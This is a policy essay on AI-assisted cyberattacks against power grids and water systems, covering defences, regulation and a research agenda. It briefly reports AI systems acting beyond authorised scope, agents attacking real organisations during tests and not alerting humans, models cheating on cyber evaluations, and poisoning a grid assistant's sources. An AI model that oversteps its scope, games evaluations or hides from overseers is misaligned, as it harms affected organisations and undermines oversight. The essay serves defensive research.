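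Tests of a model's abilities can miss the danger that it will act beyond its authorised scope. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within that scope in internal tests. None of the cyber thresholds in the table measures this, so a model could fall short of "Critical" and still break into a company that nobody had told it to attack.

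## What would prevent such attacks or limit the damage?

Safeguards on AI models can slow attackers down, but they don't protect a water pump that anyone on the internet can switch off. They also get harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that cost. The paper therefore also recommends adaptation, meaning changes that reduce the harm from AI capabilities that people already have access to.

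Bernardi and colleagues sort these changes by when they act. Avoidance makes an attack harder to attempt, or less attractive because the attacker expects punishment. Defence makes an attempt less likely to do damage, and remedy limits the consequences of any damage. In their infrastructure example, terrorists use AI to attack essential systems. Governments could agree to prosecute the attackers across borders, share warnings so that defenders can react sooner, prepare backup power for hospitals, and practise restarting the grid. They offer these measures as illustrations and make no claims about their merits, so the evidence has to come mostly from real incidents.

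Power and water companies can divide their own options in the same way.

| When it helps | Measure | Main cost | Who would normally pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Take controllers off the public internet | A secure gateway, or more driving between sites | The utility |
| Before | Replace default passwords | Minutes per device, plus keeping track of the new ones | The utility, or the manufacturer for new devices |
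| Before | Separate office and plant networks | Engineers' time and slower access to data | The utility |
| During | Run equipment by hand | Staff, drills and manual controls | The utility |
| During | Independent safety devices | Equipment, testing and some false shutdowns | The plant's owner |
| During | Isolate parts of the grid | Local generation and controls | Grid companies, through bills |
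| After | Restart plans | Exercises, and power stations that can start alone | Grid companies, through bills |
| After | Spare transformers | Millions of dollars each for equipment that may sit unused | Utilities jointly, or taxpayers |
| After | Emergency radio | Radios, batteries and practice | Utilities and local government |
| After | Food distribution | Stocks that need replacing, and fuel for lorries | Governments and households |

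### Closing the easy ways in

Hackers find exposed controllers by scanning huge numbers of internet addresses. These scans don't find controllers that are off the public internet, even if AI increases the number of attackers searching. The evidence for keeping controllers off the public internet is unusually direct, because both the Iranian-affiliated campaign against American controllers and the attack on French supermarkets depended on exposed devices.

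But utilities connected these devices so that one person could look after several pumping stations without driving between them. A utility can keep remote access and put the controllers behind a gateway that requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The account that Colonial Pipeline's attackers used did not require a second proof. The gateway can also have flaws, so someone has to keep it up to date.

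Changing the factory password would have closed the route hackers used at Aliquippa. It won't help if a controller accepts commands without a password, as many older ones do.

Separating the office network from the plant takes more work. An engineer has to find every connection between them, close the ones nobody needs and put a firewall on the rest. Some plants use a one-way device that lets production data out but nothing back in. Separation would probably have prevented the 2020 shutdown at an American gas company, but not necessarily the one at Colonial, where the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls. A capable AI model may still find a way across, as one sometimes did in AISI's undefended simulation.

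These measures would block most of the crude attacks that have hit small American utilities, but they are much less likely to stop a state team that can spend months looking for another way in.

### Why small utilities leave them open

Some waterworks still use factory-set passwords, even though changing one can take only minutes. Philip Stupak, a former assistant national cyber director at the White House, explains in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) that a small utility typically has one to three technical employees, who each do several jobs. Geller's *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (2026) adds that rural systems are severely short of money.

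The person who could change the password may also have to repair a burst water main. A mistake in changing it could cut off the water that afternoon, while an attack may never happen.

Small utilities also have fewer customers to share the bill. If security monitoring cost $10,000 a year (an invented figure), a town of 500 households would pay $20 per household, while a city of a million households would pay one cent each. The town's own losses from an attack might not justify the expense. Hundreds of such towns losing water in the same week would be a national problem, but no single town has a reason to pay to prevent that, which is a good argument for states or the federal government to pay. Participants at the conference MeriTalk covered also suggested pooled services and contributions from data-centre companies that depend on local water.

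Volunteers have tried to help water utilities improve their security. According to the University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026), a group called DEF CON Franklin recruited nearly 450 experts over two years and paired many of them with utilities in seven states. The volunteers strengthened individual utilities, but the organisers concluded that they couldn't reach the whole country that way. About 45,500 American community water systems serve fewer than 10,000 people each, roughly a hundred systems for every volunteer.

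In August 2026 the group and the National Rural Water Association therefore opened the Water Watch Center, which pays security companies to watch small utilities' networks for intruders. Geller reports that by late November it was providing free help in 26 states. Teale (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that just over 100 systems had contacted the centre, only about 0.2% of the small ones.

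The White House is trying a similar approach in Texas with Project Watershed 250, which offers water utilities free assessments, hands-on help with repairs and new defensive tools. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the pilot will last six months from 31 August and that Microsoft, Google and Dragos are among the companies contributing.

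The White House's pilot program to secure water systems in Texas was still running in December 2026, too early for final results. Its success will also be hard to judge because, as MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas* points out, the official announcement didn't specify how many utilities would join. The free help may end with the pilot, and a utility that can't afford a security specialist now probably won't be able to afford one in March.

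### Carrying on without the computers

Manual operation limits the damage from an attack because the intruder's commands no longer reach the equipment. In the July attacks, workers in Braham and Plymouth used it to restore or maintain service.

Manual operation works less well when many sites fail at once or the attack goes on for weeks. Keeping one person at a pumping station around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which three technicians could just manage by working 56 hours each, with no time left for a second station. Many stations need only occasional visits, so a small utility could cover more of them than this, though probably not for long. Plants also have to keep their manual controls and practise using them, even though this seems wasteful when nothing is wrong.

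Independent safety devices protect equipment even if nobody notices the intruder. A spring-loaded valve that opens at a set pressure has no software to alter. In the Triton attack, the intruders could reach the safety devices because they were computers on a network. The sprinklers in a French stockroom needed no signal from the hacked refrigerators, but they flooded the room, and such damage can be expensive even when a safety device works.

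On a power grid, operators can disconnect a failing region before the failure spreads to its neighbours. During the April 2025 blackout, automatic equipment disconnected the main lines between Spain and France, and the blackout stopped almost entirely at the border. The disconnection did not help Spain and Portugal. To keep its power on after being disconnected, a region needs enough power stations of its own and equipment that can match their output to demand within seconds. A hospital or waterworks can run on its own generators for as long as it can get fuel.

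### Restarting the grid and feeding people

Spain's quick recovery in 2025 suggests that restart plans work when the equipment is intact and operators trust their computers. After a cyberattack, operators may not trust them, as in the Lloyd's scenario. Utilities could restart sooner if they kept an offline copy of each controller's program, so that engineers could check whether an intruder had changed anything and load a clean version. The copies cost little, but someone has to update them after every legitimate change.

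Damaged transformers take longer to replace because manufacturers build large ones to order. RAND researchers searched ten years of American import data for signs of vulnerable supply, such as price spikes or dependence on one country. Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo (2026), in *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*, report that large power transformers were among the components they flagged. The method identifies equipment that deserves a closer look but doesn't prove there is a shortage.

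A single utility has little reason to buy an expensive spare transformer that it may never use, but several utilities could share one if their transformers were similar enough. Storms, accidents and physical attacks are better reasons to buy spares than cyberattacks are, because it's unclear whether hackers can reliably destroy a large transformer.

T&D World's *DOE Launches $237M Grid SCALED Initiative to Boost Domestic Supply Chains* describes $237 million in US government funding for domestic grid components, including up to $50 million for refurbishing and reusing old equipment. The money is for production and refurbishment, not a national stock of finished spares, and full applications aren't due until February 2027. The government could spend $5,000 on every small community water system in the country for about the same sum.

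Repair crews also need to talk to each other when phones fail. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by a retired US Army officer, recommends the military practice of planning four ways to communicate: a primary, an alternative, a contingency and an emergency method. A power company might use mobile phones, then landlines, satellite phones and finally radio. The backups have to be independent enough that one failure doesn't disable them all. Satellite phones, for example, need a way to charge when the grid is down.

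The same essay points out that the United States usually responds to a disaster by sending crews and supplies from unaffected regions. An attack on many regions at once would leave fewer places able to help, so the essay recommends local stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine. Models of the food supply suggest that a country could feed itself through a blackout of a few weeks if people shared the available food, so the main task would be moving food to places that have run out. That would require reserving fuel for lorries and having a way to hand out food when shops can't take card payments.

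The essay also proposes encouraging households to buy generators and batteries. Generators and candles caused half of the confirmed deaths in the Iberian blackout, so a programme that subsidised generators without carbon monoxide alarms could kill people. Stored food and water are safer, though poor households would need help to buy them.

### What the rules require

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the high-voltage grid. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), prohibits a purchase only after the Secretary of Energy finds that the supplier has links to a country of concern and that the deal poses too great a risk. The headline of NDTV Profit's *Trump Declares National Emergency, Bans Use Of Foreign Equipment* (2026) therefore overstates the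 immediate effect. Mondaq's *Trump Executive Order Targets Foreign-Sourced Bulk-power Equipment, Expands Department Of Energy Authority* (2026) lists eight countries of concern and predicts that the order will affect Chinese suppliers most.

The secretary can also make companies isolate or replace equipment they already have, after considering whether safe replacements exist. The order sets up no fund for this, so the owners would pay and probably pass the cost on to customers. The Department of Energy (2026) asked the industry for comments in September. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) gives about 24 December as the deadline for the detailed rules, and there was no sign of them by late November.

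The order could reduce the danger from shared foreign equipment such as solar inverters, but it leaves out local distribution and waterworks. Hackers caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine through local power distributors, and the Siemens controllers in the August 2026 warning come from Germany, which isn't on the list. In *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, Trabish (2026) reports a related complaint from people in the industry that the order restricts equipment by where it comes from, not by what it can do. In a commentary by Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, Frank Willey stresses the need to manufacture credible alternatives to risky parts.

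The European Commission had already barred Chinese-made inverters from publicly funded energy projects, according to NDTV Profit. The EU's broader rules cover how companies behave and how products work. Its NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires operators in sectors such as energy and water to manage cyber risks and give an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. It generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 employees, which avoids burdening small utilities but leaves out many of the least protected ones.

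The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts more of the cost of security on manufacturers. From December 2027, they must sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Products already on sale by then are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, so an old refrigerator controller could stay as vulnerable as it is now.

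Britain has regulated the security of essential services since 2018, and in November 2025 its government introduced a bill to extend those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Since 2024 Britain has also banned shared default passwords on consumer products such as smart televisions, but not on industrial controllers.

### Who would be in charge?

If power, fuel and communications failed together, someone would have to decide whether scarce diesel went to hospital generators or to the crews restarting the grid. CSIS finds a gap in how the United States would make such decisions. CISA coordinates the national response to a major cyberattack but has no clear power to direct other agencies, and the group that would bring those agencies together is an informal forum.

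CSIS proposes a stronger lead agency and a physical operations centre, where officials from CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and local government could work even if their networks failed. This would probably help, because the president can settle a dispute between two departments but not hundreds of small ones a day. CSIS says the government handled recent smaller incidents poorly but doesn't name any, so it's hard to tell how much harm weak coordination has done.

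The centre would solve only part of the problem. Private companies own most American infrastructure and don't have to cooperate with the government, except under some regulations, contracts and emergency powers. Information may also reach Washington slowly. On 30 July the FBI said it had reports from 27 water providers in at least seven states, while Minnesota alone counted more than 30 affected systems. The two may have counted differently or at different times, but officials choosing where to send help would need to know which figure was right.

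CSIS notes that some organisations that share warnings between companies have started charging membership fees after funding cuts. Removing the fees would be cheap, but a utility with two technicians also needs someone to read a warning and act on it. A phone call from a contractor may therefore do more good than another free data feed.

### Prevention or resilience?

Measures that work during and after an attack provide what engineers usually call resilience, the ability to keep essential services going and restore the rest quickly. Resilience has the great advantage of also helping when there is no attacker. For example, a solar storm can drive damaging currents through transformers connected to long power lines. Stronger passwords can't prevent that damage, but a spare transformer in a warehouse would survive the storm because it isn't connected to those lines.

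Faster recovery can be a better investment than preventing cyberattacks because it also reduces losses from other causes. In a hypothetical example, a power company loses an average of $2 million a year to cyberattacks and $8 million to storms and faults. Prevention that halves the cyber losses saves $1 million a year, while faster recovery that cuts all losses by a fifth saves $2 million. If the two cost the same, prevention becomes the better investment only once cyber losses exceed about $5.3 million a year. AI could push them that high for some utilities, but the largest American blackouts so far have all had other causes.

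Prevention stops theft and extortion as well as outages, and one change by a manufacturer can protect thousands of sites. It matters most when many regions are attacked at once, because resilience depends on crews and spare parts that would already be in use elsewhere. The cheapest preventive steps should therefore come first nearly everywhere. After that, resilience is probably the better use of money for grids and large waterworks, because it doesn't depend on guessing how the next attacker will get in.

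The main objection to relying on resilience is that it does little about nuclear escalation or stolen AI systems, the ways a cyberattack seems most likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe. A restart plan can't help an officer facing a false missile warning or recover a stolen model, and preventing that theft depends on the AI developer's own security. Quick recovery might make a government less inclined to retaliate for a blackout, and manual controls would help a utility under attack from an uncontrolled AI agent, but neither would stop someone from using a stolen model to design a biological weapon.

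Someone concerned only with preventing human extinction would therefore have better uses for the money than protecting water pumps, but protecting them is still worthwhile for a government that also wants to avoid a few thousand deaths in a week-long blackout.

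## What should a research agenda investigate?

Deciding how to divide money between spare power transformers and security at AI companies requires facts that nobody has collected. For example, there is no good estimate of how many waterworks could run by hand for a month. Several research agendas cover parts of the subject, but most start from what might go wrong with AI models, so they leave out some of the factors that determine how bad an attack could get.

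### An agenda from 2023

A research agenda on existential cybersecurity risks appeared in 2023 as a forum post. Its author called it brainstorming and asked for feedback. It covers cybersecurity risks that cause failures in AI models or result from them, and it ranks four priorities:

1. Prevent theft from leading AI companies, and regulate which models anyone may download.
2. Protect those companies and their regulators against careless or malicious insiders.
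3. Make AI-based defences more reliable, especially for biosecurity monitoring, suppliers of synthetic biology and advanced chips, election candidates' data and satellite operators.
4. Find ways to prove that a person, not an AI system, produced a message, at least for important decision-makers and news organisations.

The priorities come from a list of ten risks, which have fared very differently since.

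| Risk on the 2023 list | Public evidence by late 2026 | Is it cybersecurity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing control of AI weights, code or data | Leaks of older models and break-ins at AI companies | Yes |
| Failure of AI that controls weapons | No known disaster | Only if someone tampers with it |
| Escape of an advanced AI system | AI agents attacked real organisations during tests | Yes |
| Tampering with a model during development | Signs that corrupting training data is easier than people believed | Yes |
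| Disruption of decisions about AI | Little | Partly |
| AI misinformation in democracies | Studies of persuasion, with no clear link to extinction | Mostly not |
| Unauthorised use of AI computing | Little at the scale of a leading model | Yes |
| Blocked supplies of chips or power for AI | Little | Partly |
| Permanent tyranny or lost access to space | None from a cyberattack | Partly |
| Threats nobody has thought of | Impossible to test | Unclear |

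Evidence about escape has grown the most. In 2023 no publicly known model had the abilities that worried the author, who expected this to change. The author also thought human misuse would create more lasting dangers than misbehaving AI, because AI systems rarely tried to avoid notice. That assumption looks less safe now. None of the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach alerted a human, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. Testers therefore can't assume a model's score reflects its ability, although cheating isn't the same as hiding.

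The priority on theft also remains justified. The author asked how a model's measured abilities could determine its security level, and RAND's five security levels and the new SL5 standard are attempts at an answer. AISI found that, on cyber tasks, the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

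The agenda should include research on misinformation combined with attacks on infrastructure, but not general research on elections. False reports that tap water is poisonous, or that a rival has launched missiles, could make a real attack much worse. *A Possible Two-Prongued Kill Chain* describes an attack on infrastructure combined with an influence campaign at a moment of political strain, though its author calls the scenario a stress test, not a forecast. Including all misinformation would stretch the word cybersecurity too far, because a false video can do great harm without anyone breaking into a computer, and studying propaganda takes different skills from studying power stations.

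### Satellites

The 2023 author proposed that hackers who controlled satellites or rockets could destroy communications satellites or create so much debris that people could no longer use space. On this view, even temporary damage might be existential if it kept countries from cooperating for so long that other man-made dangers grew too large to control.

This is a weak argument for an existential risk. Debris in the lowest orbits falls back to Earth within years. Debris in higher orbits can last for centuries, but humanity could survive a long delay in leaving the planet. The claim about lost cooperation would need evidence that countries couldn't cooperate by cable and radio. Hackers disrupted a satellite network on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but they did it by wiping customers' modems on the ground.

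Satellites that warn of missile launches deserve more attention than debris, since a government that loses them in a crisis may fear a nuclear attack. Researchers could also find out which power and phone networks would fail without satellite time signals, and how long backup clocks would keep them running.

### The missing blackout

A grid blackout isn't among the ten risks. The agenda mentions infrastructure mainly as a place to install better defences, and power supply as something AI data centres need. A hacker who uses a reliable AI model to black out a city hasn't made the model fail, so the attack falls outside the agenda's scope. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* covered the scenario in 2024, and GovAI later analysed it in more depth.

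In their August 2026 survey, Thapa and colleagues start with companies that run infrastructure and use AI themselves. In their main example, a grid company has an AI assistant that consults manuals and past incident reports. An attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation, and an operator under pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays the repair.

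Five of the survey's six open problems concern AI inside a utility. Operators need to trace advice to an authorised source, record where each AI component came from, limit what the AI may do while it runs, give it narrow and reversible powers, and plan for incidents that involve it. The sixth is how to test attacks under realistic conditions, with old equipment, human procedures and failures that spread.

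The two agendas overlap on tampering with models, but on little else. The survey's open problems don't include stolen weights or nuclear escalation, and neither agenda covers how long a blackout would have to last before a society couldn't recover. The survey contributes a useful measurement, the time from the first unsafe action until operators have confirmed that the danger is contained. The measurement matters because a detector that raises an alarm in one second helps little if operators need three hours to decide whether to believe it.

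Other groups focus on what governments should do. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. CSIS wants stronger coordination of the response to a large attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) sets out policy options from a meeting the federation held with the Future of Life Institute in July 2025. Better research would help with all of these, because an operations centre needs different staff and supplies for a three-day blackout than for a three-month one.

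### Who is already working on this?

Public laboratories have built much of the equipment needed for these studies. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a system for testing AI in simulated power networks. Researchers can change one element at a time, such as the model's tools, or make a task harder until the model fails. NLR, the American national laboratory formerly called NREL, studies how AI could plan and carry out attacks on energy equipment. Its cyber range can imitate entire utility networks while running large power experiments, according to an NLR fact sheet (2026).

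Private funding is less settled. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers provably secure systems and AI that finds flaws, but the institute is changing the programme's focus and expects to fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026. The funder expects to give more in that area but wants its staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves. It has a separate call on biological threats, including those that AI makes worse. None of these calls is specifically about attacks on power or water systems.

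The answers to seven questions would most change how seriously people should take the risk. Researchers could study all seven with existing methods, though some of the questions would require cooperation from utilities, governments or AI companies.

### When does an outage become irreversible?

A blackout becomes permanent if equipment fails faster than people can repair it. A simple model shows what researchers would have to measure. Let w be the share of the grid that works. Each month engineers repair a fraction r × w of the broken part, because repairs themselves need electricity, and a fraction b of the working part breaks or comes under attack:

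monthly change in w = r × w × (1 − w) − b × w

With invented rates of r = 30% and b = 10%, the grid settles at two-thirds of its normal capacity. With r = 10% and b = 15%, it shrinks towards nothing. If foreign crews can also repair 2% of the broken part each month without using local power, that second grid instead settles at about 22%, which could keep the most essential services going. A little outside help may therefore matter more than the attack in determining whether a collapse becomes total.

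Engineers could estimate the two rates from Ukraine's repairs under bombardment and from Puerto Rico, where some customers waited almost a year for power after a hurricane in 2017. Neither case was a cyberattack, so laboratories would also have to test what hackers can break. Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator with remote commands in 2007, but that generator was far smaller than the ones in power stations. Researchers could then feed the rates into Blouin and colleagues' published model of the food supply.

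If realistic rates led to near-total grid failure even with manual operation and foreign help, a blackout would become a serious candidate for an existential catastrophe. People who care only about extinction could stop treating a blackout alone as a threat if the grid nearly always settled above a fifth of its capacity.

### What limits a large attack?

GovAI judged that the hard part of a $100 billion grid attack is coordinating many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Most tests of AI instead measure whether a person or a model can break into one small network.

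RAND's trial of 157 people generally found no significant uplift from AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, while nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to an AI agent that can run commands by itself (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge.

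The trial's size also limited the effects it could detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 30%, researchers need about 62 people in each group. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, they need about 435. RAND had fewer than 80 in each group before dividing participants by skill.

It isn't clear who gains most from AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that AI helped experienced teams in a hacking competition, while less skilled teams that used it had weaker results. The organiser, Hack The Box, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. If teams chose whether to use AI, as competitors usually do, the groups may also have differed in other ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that many teams meant to work alongside the AI but handed it whole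 tasks under pressure. A good trial therefore needs a group in which the AI works alone, and a record of what the people and the AI each did in mixed teams.

A more informative trial would give small teams one simulated utility, then five, then twenty, with different equipment at each. The teams would have to keep their access for several weeks while simulated staff replaced machines and changed passwords. Half the utilities would have active defenders. This matters because *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) found that AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts on networks that didn't respond, and that monitoring was the critical factor when defenders were active.

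Research should measure how much human work each extra target requires. If ten people need a month to attack one utility and twenty months to attack twenty, AI hasn't removed the limit set by human labour. But if they can attack all twenty in six weeks without anyone noticing, a criminal group has gained something close to the reach of a state. The cyber range used for these tests would have to be completely cut off from the internet, since AISI's agents have already attacked real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

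### Would separate countries fail together?

Suppose attackers try to black out ten countries and have a 10% chance of succeeding in each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least five succeed is about 0.16%. If all ten grids rely on one component that fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance of at least five succeeding rises to 10%, about sixty times as high. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

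Regulators in each country could ask grid companies who makes their controllers, who can update them remotely and how much power depends on each supplier, then share only the totals with an international team. Continental Europe's grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of about 3,000 megawatts, so it would be alarming to find a single remote service that could switch off 5,000 megawatts of solar panels. These figures would also help show whether spreading generation over many solar and battery sites makes a grid harder to black out, as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory argues.

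The inventory should include AI. Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised model could affect every utility that uses it, although they admit that evidence for such spread is sparse. If the totals showed that no supplier had more than a small share in several countries, a worldwide blackout would look much less plausible. If a few suppliers were used everywhere, researchers would then test whether the same fault works on the different versions their customers run.

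### Who would want it?

Motive is the hardest of the seven to study because potential attackers are unlikely to answer surveys. Researchers could instead record what each violent group since about 1970 wanted, how much money and technical skill it had, and whether it ever tried to use computers to cause physical harm. Groups with both the means and the wish to cause mass death do exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists and money. But such groups are rare, so the sample would be small. If none of 50 comparable groups had tried a destructive cyberattack, the true share that would try one could still be as high as 6%.

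For states, the more useful question may be how they could cause a catastrophe unintentionally. Most of the former officials and experts Axios interviewed thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI that carries out attacks and detects them while reporting to human decision-makers. Researchers could test AI's effect on escalation in war games by giving officials from several countries the same ambiguous break-in, with or without an AI system's assessment, and comparing how often they escalate. If they escalated much more often with the assessment, that would be a strong reason to keep such assessments out of a nuclear crisis until the problem was fixed. Credible evidence that a well-funded group was seeking an indiscriminate blackout would matter even more, because deterrence might not restrain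 the group.

### How well can operators work without computers?

Whether utilities can run without their digital controls is unusually easy to find out, since researchers can ask operators to switch the controls off. Regulators could choose 100 utilities at random and have them run this way for a week, with engineers ready to step in. If 60 managed it, the true share of all utilities that could would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The choice has to be random because utilities that volunteer will tend to be those that have practised. Each utility would also have to notify the hospitals it serves and be able to end the test immediately.

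Restarting a whole region's power grid is too dangerous to rehearse on real customers, so researchers have to rely on exercises. SANS Institute (2026), a cybersecurity training organisation, built a working power-generation system for NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise, in which 16 teams had to keep a national-scale grid running. Organisers could give half the teams clean offline copies of their controllers' programs and compare how quickly the two groups recover. A single exercise could distinguish only a large difference from chance, such as seven of eight teams recovering against two of eight, but results could be combined over several years.

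A research agenda should investigate how long utilities can operate manually. If most could do so for a month, the long blackouts that lead to famine would look far less likely. But if many failed on the second day, governments should pay for staff and manual controls before buying more detection software.

### Do defensive tools reach small utilities?

According to S&P Global, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a channel for infrastructure operators, the government and leading AI companies to fix security flaws before attackers use them. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The US Energy Department funds a separate programme in which APPA, the association of local public power companies, helps its members assess their security.

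Cost may still stop the tools from helping. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, argues that the strongest AI is becoming expensive to run and that defenders have to use it on everything they own. If a thorough check cost $500 per system (an invented figure), a utility with 1,000 systems would have to pay $500,000, while an attacker could check just one for $500.

A programme could invite utilities in random order and divide them into three groups. One would get AI tools straight away, another the tools and visits from a technician, and the last would wait a year. Researchers would count the controllers still exposed to the internet, which they can do from outside without relying on the utilities' reports. If tools alone cut that number by half, governments should hand them out as widely as possible. If only the visited utilities improved, the money should go to technicians.

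### How secure must model weights be?

Companies could test their protection by paying outsiders to steal a decoy, a meaningless file as large as the real weights and kept on the same kind of server behind the same controls. The testers would get an OC3 budget and perhaps one employee's account. The company would record whether they got the decoy out, how much of it they had taken before anyone noticed, and how long it took to stop them. Nobody can hire an OC5 team, so a pass would be little evidence of protection against the most capable states. A failure would be much more conclusive, and a company that loses the decoy to ten people shouldn't keep a model with dangerous unreleased abilities on that system.

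The value of security also depends on how soon everyone else catches up. At the lag AISI measured, stopping the theft of a released model preserves a lead of four to seven months. If the lag fell to one month, expensive protection for released models would achieve much less, and companies should spend the money on unreleased ones. ARI points out that foreign rivals also want to distil American models, that is, train new models on their answers. A thief who can do that doesn't need the weights, so researchers should test how much dangerous ability a distilled copy keeps.

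### Which questions should come first?

Funders often compare problems by importance (how much an answer would matter), tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on the problem). The scores below are rough judgements from 1 to 5, and each total is the product of the three scores. "Broad" means concern for any large disaster, and "extinction" means concern only for human extinction.

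| Question | Importance (broad / extinction) | Tractability | Neglectedness | Total (broad / extinction) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual work and restart | 4 / 2 | 5 | 3 | 60 / 30 |
| Failures across countries | 4 / 3 | 3 | 4 | 48 / 36 |
| Tools for small utilities | 3 / 1 | 5 | 3 | 45 / 15 |
| What limits large attacks | 5 / 3 | 4 | 2 | 40 / 24 |
| Security of weights | 4 / 5 | 3 | 3 | 36 / 45 |
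| Who would want it | 4 / 5 | 2 | 4 | 32 / 40 |
| Irreversible outages | 2 / 3 | 3 | 4 | 24 / 36 |

Studies of manual operation make sense as a starting point for someone with broad concerns, because they are simple and their results would also help after storms. Someone concerned only with extinction would do better to start with model weights and motives, and can leave small utilities to others. Research on what limits large attacks is less neglected because AISI, RAND and the American laboratories already test AI attackers, though few of those tests involve many targets at once.

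Small differences in the totals mean very little. If AI companies were already doing good secret research on their own security, the neglectedness score for protecting model weights would fall to 2 and its extinction total to 30, below three other questions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* argues that AI able to carry out an entire attack on infrastructure by itself could be a superweapon comparable to nuclear weapons. A reader who accepts that comparison might give the question about limits on large attacks a 5 for extinction, which would raise its total from 24 to 40. The comparison seems too strong for a blackout that engineers can repair, but it is more plausible for an attack that starts a war.

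### What researchers shouldn't publish

Some of these studies would produce instructions for the attacks they investigate. The inventory of shared suppliers would show attackers where one break-in does the most damage. The trial with twenty utilities would produce working prompts, tools and records of what the defenders missed, and the decoy test would reveal how to steal from an AI company. Researchers shouldn't publish any of this material, and they shouldn't name the sites and products involved until the flaws are fixed.

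Researchers can usually publish success rates, recovery times, costs and the number of people in each group. Funders and regulators need these figures, which give attackers little practical help. The detailed estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* are a good precedent. But leaving out the code may protect less than it used to. AISI has tested whether AI agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information in published papers, and someone should run the same test on papers about attacks before journals rely on leaving code out.

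Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes, as with Frenos's study of unnamed models. Restricted review could restore some of that scrutiny. The researchers would publish their design and main planned measurements before starting. Afterwards, a few reviewers, including an engineer from a utility and at least one person who doubted the study's premise, would read everything in a secure room and publish a signed opinion and any dissent. The researchers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so that readers could check that a later release matched the original.

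Affected manufacturers and utilities should get a study's details first. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing such details, which is too short for controllers that take a year to patch, so the waiting period should depend on how many owners have installed the fix. Some owners never update their equipment, so a study shouldn't stay restricted until every owner has. The reviewers, not the manufacturer, should decide when the restriction ends.

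Restricted files also leak. In 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security accidentally released more than 800 pages about the 2007 generator test in reply to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name. It is safest to record only as much dangerous detail as the research question requires. A study of restart times, for example, needs to record which equipment stopped and when it came back, but not a working method for stopping it.
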